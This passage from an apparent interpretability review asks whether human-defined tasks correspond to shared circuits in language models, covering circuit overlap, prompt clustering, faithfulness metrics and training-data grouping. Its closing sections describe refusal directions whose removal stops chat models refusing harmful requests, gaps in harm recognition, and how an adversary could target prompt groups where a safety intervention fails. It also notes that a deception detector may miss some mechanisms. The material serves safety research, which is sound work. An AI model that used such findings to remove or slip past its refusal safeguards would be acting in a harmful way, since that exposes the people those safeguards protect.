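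Some evidence points against fragmentation. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that give an instruction for the same task. On average, 73 percent of the attention heads that the paper calls lexical task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. These heads also produced the same outputs for both, while their outputs for other tasks often differed. For simple tasks like these, the human category seems to match something real in the model, even though the wording changes much more than when "while" is swapped for "then".

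### Components that serve many tasks

Human categories can also separate prompts that a model handles with the same parts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that 78 percent of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect object identification were also in its circuit for a task about the colours of objects. People would be unlikely to group these tasks together. The overlap could mean that the model uses one algorithm for both, such as removing the wrong candidates from a list and copying the remaining one.

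Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that the model might instead need a shared component for everything. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. For each prompt, they selected the most important 10 percent of components, and they defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They then removed the circuit and measured how much accuracy the model lost on that task and on the others. They repeated this with single neurons instead of whole components, and with two methods of scoring importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

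| Parts and scoring method | Share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

At the level of whole components, prompts from one task have nearly the same circuit, but so do prompts from unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. An overlap like 78 percent is therefore weak evidence that two tasks share an algorithm, unless unrelated tasks overlap much less.

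Neurons show the reverse pattern. Removing a task's own neurons harms performance on it much more than removing another task's neurons, but few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. We would expect this for addition if the model uses a bag of heuristics, since a sum in the sixties would need different neurons from a sum in the two hundreds. Li and Subramani tried features from sparse autoencoders in one model and got much the same result as with neurons. No human-defined task corresponded, at any of these levels, to a set of parts that all its prompts used and other tasks did not.

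### Do groups taken from the model do better?

The evidence so far shows that prompts in the same human category often don't share a mechanism, but it doesn't establish that prompts grouped using a model do. Nobody seems to have compared QDG clusters with human labels by intervening on the model. The nearest experiment is by Rai and colleagues, who grouped prompts with DCD-Cluster, a method that uses the importance scores of edges instead of QDG's parameter gradients. Each score combines how much the activation on an edge differs between the prompt and its counterfactual and how sensitive the answer is to that activation.

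For each prompt, they kept the smallest set of edges that accounted for 99 percent of the total importance. They compressed each prompt's list of edges to 20 numbers and grouped similar prompts with k-means. They then found a circuit for each group and tested it on held-out prompts, and did the same with random groups.

When the prompts came from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. GPT-2's circuits for clusters of repeated sequences worked on repeated sequences but almost never on sentences about Mary and John, and circuits for clusters of those sentences showed the reverse pattern. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on all the tasks. The method had no access to the task labels, so the edges contain information about which task a prompt belongs to. But people would have divided these prompts correctly without looking inside the model.

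The more important question is whether clusters reveal differences within a task that people miss. Rai and colleagues first looked at the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. All the prompts about indirect objects, and 87 to 99 percent of those about entity binding, fell into clusters dominated by one variant. Random groups would give about 50 percent. In four of the seven pairs, different clusters' circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups produced the pattern in two of the seven pairs.

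Four against two, out of seven, is a small advantage. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers also gave the method some help by setting the number of clusters within each task to the number of variants they had written. When an automatic rule chose the number, it split the prompts too finely. DCD-Cluster can therefore recover a large difference between mechanisms, but there is little evidence that it finds subtle ones.

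Faithfulness is also unreliable on single prompts. Wu and colleagues show that extreme scores usually come from a small denominator. Suppose that switching to the counterfactual changes the whole model's output by 0.50 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another, and that the circuit's output is too high by 0.02 on both. The faithfulness is 1.04 on the first and 3 on the second, even though the circuit is equally far off. On one prompt, the error in faithfulness was about 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they added more edges. A comparison of groupings should exclude prompts on which the model barely shows the behaviour, or report the raw difference as well.

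A proper test of QDG would group one set of prompts in four ways: by QDG, by human labels, by the correct next token, and at random. Researchers would find an intervention using half of each group, then apply it to the other half and to the other groups. The best grouping would have the largest gap between the intervention's effect inside a group and its effect outside it. The next-token grouping is an important comparison because the prompts in most QDG clusters share the same correct next token. If grouping by next token did as well as QDG, the gradients would have added nothing useful.

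### Learning and the choice of training data

Human categories look better for predicting learning. Ten different models learned the simple tasks written by Liu, Sun and colleagues in a similar order, and no set of model-derived units has yet matched that stability. But in the Skill-it experiments, human labels were informative in one dataset and of little use in another.

In the 2025 paper *Organize the Web*, Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and by format, so a page could be classed as a tutorial about software. People designed the categories, a large language model labelled sample pages, and small classifiers then labelled the rest. Choosing a better mixture of topics and formats improved the trained models' benchmark performance, and combining the two kinds of category helped further. The method also improved on selecting pages by quality alone.

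*R&B* argues that ready-made categories, such as a text's source, hide differences that matter for training. It regroups the texts by similarity of meaning, then uses the groups' gradients during training to adjust how often it draws on each group. Across five datasets, it matched or beat other ways of choosing a data mixture, with very little extra computation.

These results do not settle which kind of unit is better, because each method was compared only with its own baselines, not with the other method. Neither uses groups defined by a shared mechanism. *R&B* groups texts by meaning, so its groups are closer to subject categories than to quanta, and it uses gradients only to decide how much of each group to include. Both results show that training improves with better groups than the default ones, whether people or algorithms define them.

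Computations that a model learns together may also not share a mechanism. Minniti and colleagues define a primitive computation as one that a model acquires in a single coordinated change, so their unit is whatever the model learns together. But a model can learn two computations together by chance, or because both depend on the same earlier skill, and intervening on one might then leave the other unchanged. What a model learns together can also change with the mixture of training data.

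### Can people use groups taken from a model?

A group is of little use if nobody can say what is in it. Michaud estimated that about half of the 400 QDG clusters had an identifiable theme. Franco and colleagues tested automatic descriptions of the signals in their circuits by asking a language model to use them to distinguish texts that strongly activated a signal from random texts. A description only had to do better than chance to pass. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent passed, compared with 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The largest of the three models had the lowest share, which is discouraging for describing much larger ones.

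New prompts are also harder to classify with model-derived groups. A person can usually tell at once whether a request is about addition, but assigning it to a model-derived group means running the model, computing gradients or importance scores, and comparing them with those of existing groups. Rai and colleagues list classifying new prompts as an open problem, along with clusters that can't be described in terms people understand.

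### Objections to model-derived units

The units vary with the model and with the method, which critics can count against them. Variation between models is not necessarily a fault. If GPT-2 divides sentences by the order of names and Pythia divides them by wording, a correct description of the two models should include that difference. But researchers have to repeat the analysis for every new model, and perhaps for every new version of it.

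Variation between methods applied to the same model is more serious. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both, divided by the number in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since their features depend on the size of the dictionary.

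The best reply is to compare predictions instead of lists of parts. If two methods give different groups, researchers can check which groups better predict where an intervention will work. Overlap is a poor guide to function. Pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction still had a median overlap of 0.45, at which two circuits of equal size share about 62 percent of their edges. Pairs that transferred one way and pairs that transferred both ways had almost identical overlaps, 0.55 and 0.54.

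Clusters may also follow superficial properties of the text, such as the output token in the case of QDG. The clusters of sentences about Mary and John can't be following the output token, since the right answer is a different name in each sentence, but in Pythia they follow the wording instead. The method could be picking up trivial differences, or the model could be using different mechanisms for different wordings, and again one has to intervene on the model to find out which. Wu and colleagues' failed intervention on verbs makes the second possibility a serious one, at least in small models.

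A deeper objection is that we often define a behaviour by its effects. A statement is deceptive because of how it relates to the truth and to what the listener comes to believe. A model might deceive by stating something it represents as false, by leaving out an important fact, or by playing a dishonest character. These kinds of deception could well involve different mechanisms, but a person who relies on the model needs protection from all of them. A model might also use the same mechanism to write a lie and to write a liar's dialogue in a novel. A grouping based only on mechanisms would put the lie and the dialogue together, and could split deception across many groups.

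The objection is correct that studying a model's mechanisms can't establish that deception matters or where it begins. But the category "deception" may cover several mechanisms, and we can't tell how many from the category alone. A detector built from one kind of deception might therefore miss the others.

### Changing the model instead

Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. They also suggest that models might be trained to divide tasks more as people do. They see a human task as roughly a set of prompts that a person could handle with one algorithm, so a model should be able to handle them with one circuit. Having a separate method for every template is redundant. If intelligence involves finding short descriptions of data, as some theorists hold, a model that merged these methods would be more intelligent and easier to control.

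They tested whether sparse training has this effect. Most of the parameters in a sparse model are zero, which might force it to reuse one circuit for several templates. As models became sparser, circuits for different templates of a task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. For one of the two tasks tested, the overlap between templates was hardly larger than the overlap between tasks. The models may simply have packed more unrelated functions into fewer neurons.

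Li and Subramani found that in OLMo-2-1B, prompts from the same task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens of training, and fewer later. The model scored close to chance on the tasks for most of its training, so this is weak evidence about how it performs them. But nothing yet suggests that longer training makes a model's division of tasks converge on ours.

### People choose the behaviour, and the model's internals subdivide it

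A compromise is to let people decide which behaviour matters and to use the model's internals to divide it into parts. Rai and colleagues' experiments within tasks have roughly this form, and they argue that circuits should be specific to a mechanism, not to a task. One could proceed as follows:

1. People define the behaviour and collect varied examples, including different wordings, topics and languages.
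2. A method such as DCD-Cluster proposes groups based on the model's internals.
3. Researchers find an intervention on part of each group and test it on the rest of that group and on all the other groups.
4. They merge groups between which the intervention transfers in both directions, and keep the others separate.
5. They repeat the test on new prompts that people wrote without seeing the groups.

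The clusters in this procedure are only hypotheses, and the results of the interventions determine whether to keep them. It would therefore not matter much if the clustering were crude or if two methods initially produced different groups. A poor grouping would create extra work but would not by itself lead to a wrong conclusion.

Reporting results for each group also prevents the common mistake of overlooking failures concentrated in a small group. Suppose an intervention works on 95 percent of prompts in a group that makes up nine tenths of the test set, and on 10 percent of prompts in the group that makes up the rest. The overall success rate is 86.5 percent, even though the intervention fails on 90 percent of prompts in the smaller group. An adversary could identify that group and use only prompts from it.

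The merging rule assumes that groups have boundaries, but the entity-binding circuits changed gradually from one position to the next. In such cases it may be better to report the range of prompts over which an intervention works than to divide the prompts into separate groups. People can also phrase a request in unlimited ways, so no test covers all of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a human task may be unattainable. A more modest aim is to know which prompts an intervention has been shown to work on, and to be less confident about unfamiliar ones.

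### Is refusing a harmful request one task?

People have to define some behaviours, such as refusal, because what counts as harmful depends on laws, values and circumstances and can't be determined from a model's gradients. But finding out whether a model refuses all harmful requests by the same means requires studying the model.

In the influential paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found one direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. By the test of shared mechanisms, this is strong evidence that refusal counts as one task, because one intervention worked across many kinds of request.

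In later work, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several directions that each affect refusal independently, and whole regions of directions that control it. A single direction that works is therefore not necessarily the only one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) splits the behaviour into two stages, assessing harm and refusing. Changing the activations along one direction makes a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while changing them along another makes it refuse without altering its internal assessment of harm. The representation of harmfulness also varies between categories of risk.

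These findings are compatible if a model recognises different kinds of harm in different ways and passes the results to a common later stage that produces the refusal. Intervening on the common stage would affect every refusal, which would make refusal look like one mechanism. Intervening on how the model recognises fraud might not affect how it responds to requests about weapons. Refusal could then be one mechanism at the later stage and many at the earlier one. GPT-2's treatment of names has the same structure, in which different signals lead to one head that delivers the answer.

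To apply the hybrid procedure, researchers would first collect requests that the model should refuse, covering many subjects, languages and styles. They would match each with a similar but harmless request, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would seem to have improved. They would then group the requests twice, once by the activity involved in recognising harm and once by the activity involved in producing the refusal. If the common-stage account is right, the first grouping should give several groups, with interventions transferring poorly between them, and the second should give one group or a few.

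The result would matter for safety work because a developer who strengthened only the common stage would leave a model that still complied with the kinds of harmful request it failed to recognise. Improving its recognition of one kind of harm may not help with another. Models' scores on two well-known tests of responses to harmful requests belong to different statistical factors, which gives some reason to expect such gaps.

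A safety intervention may also fail on requests with unfamiliar wording. Wu and colleagues write that when circuits are used to moderate refusal, among other uses, success on the available prompts does not guarantee reliable behaviour on unfamiliar templates. Their evidence comes from grammar, names and numbers in small models, so it may not carry over to refusal in large ones. But it is a reason to test a safety intervention on requests worded differently from those used to develop it, and to report results separately for each group of requests for which the model appears to use a different mechanism.
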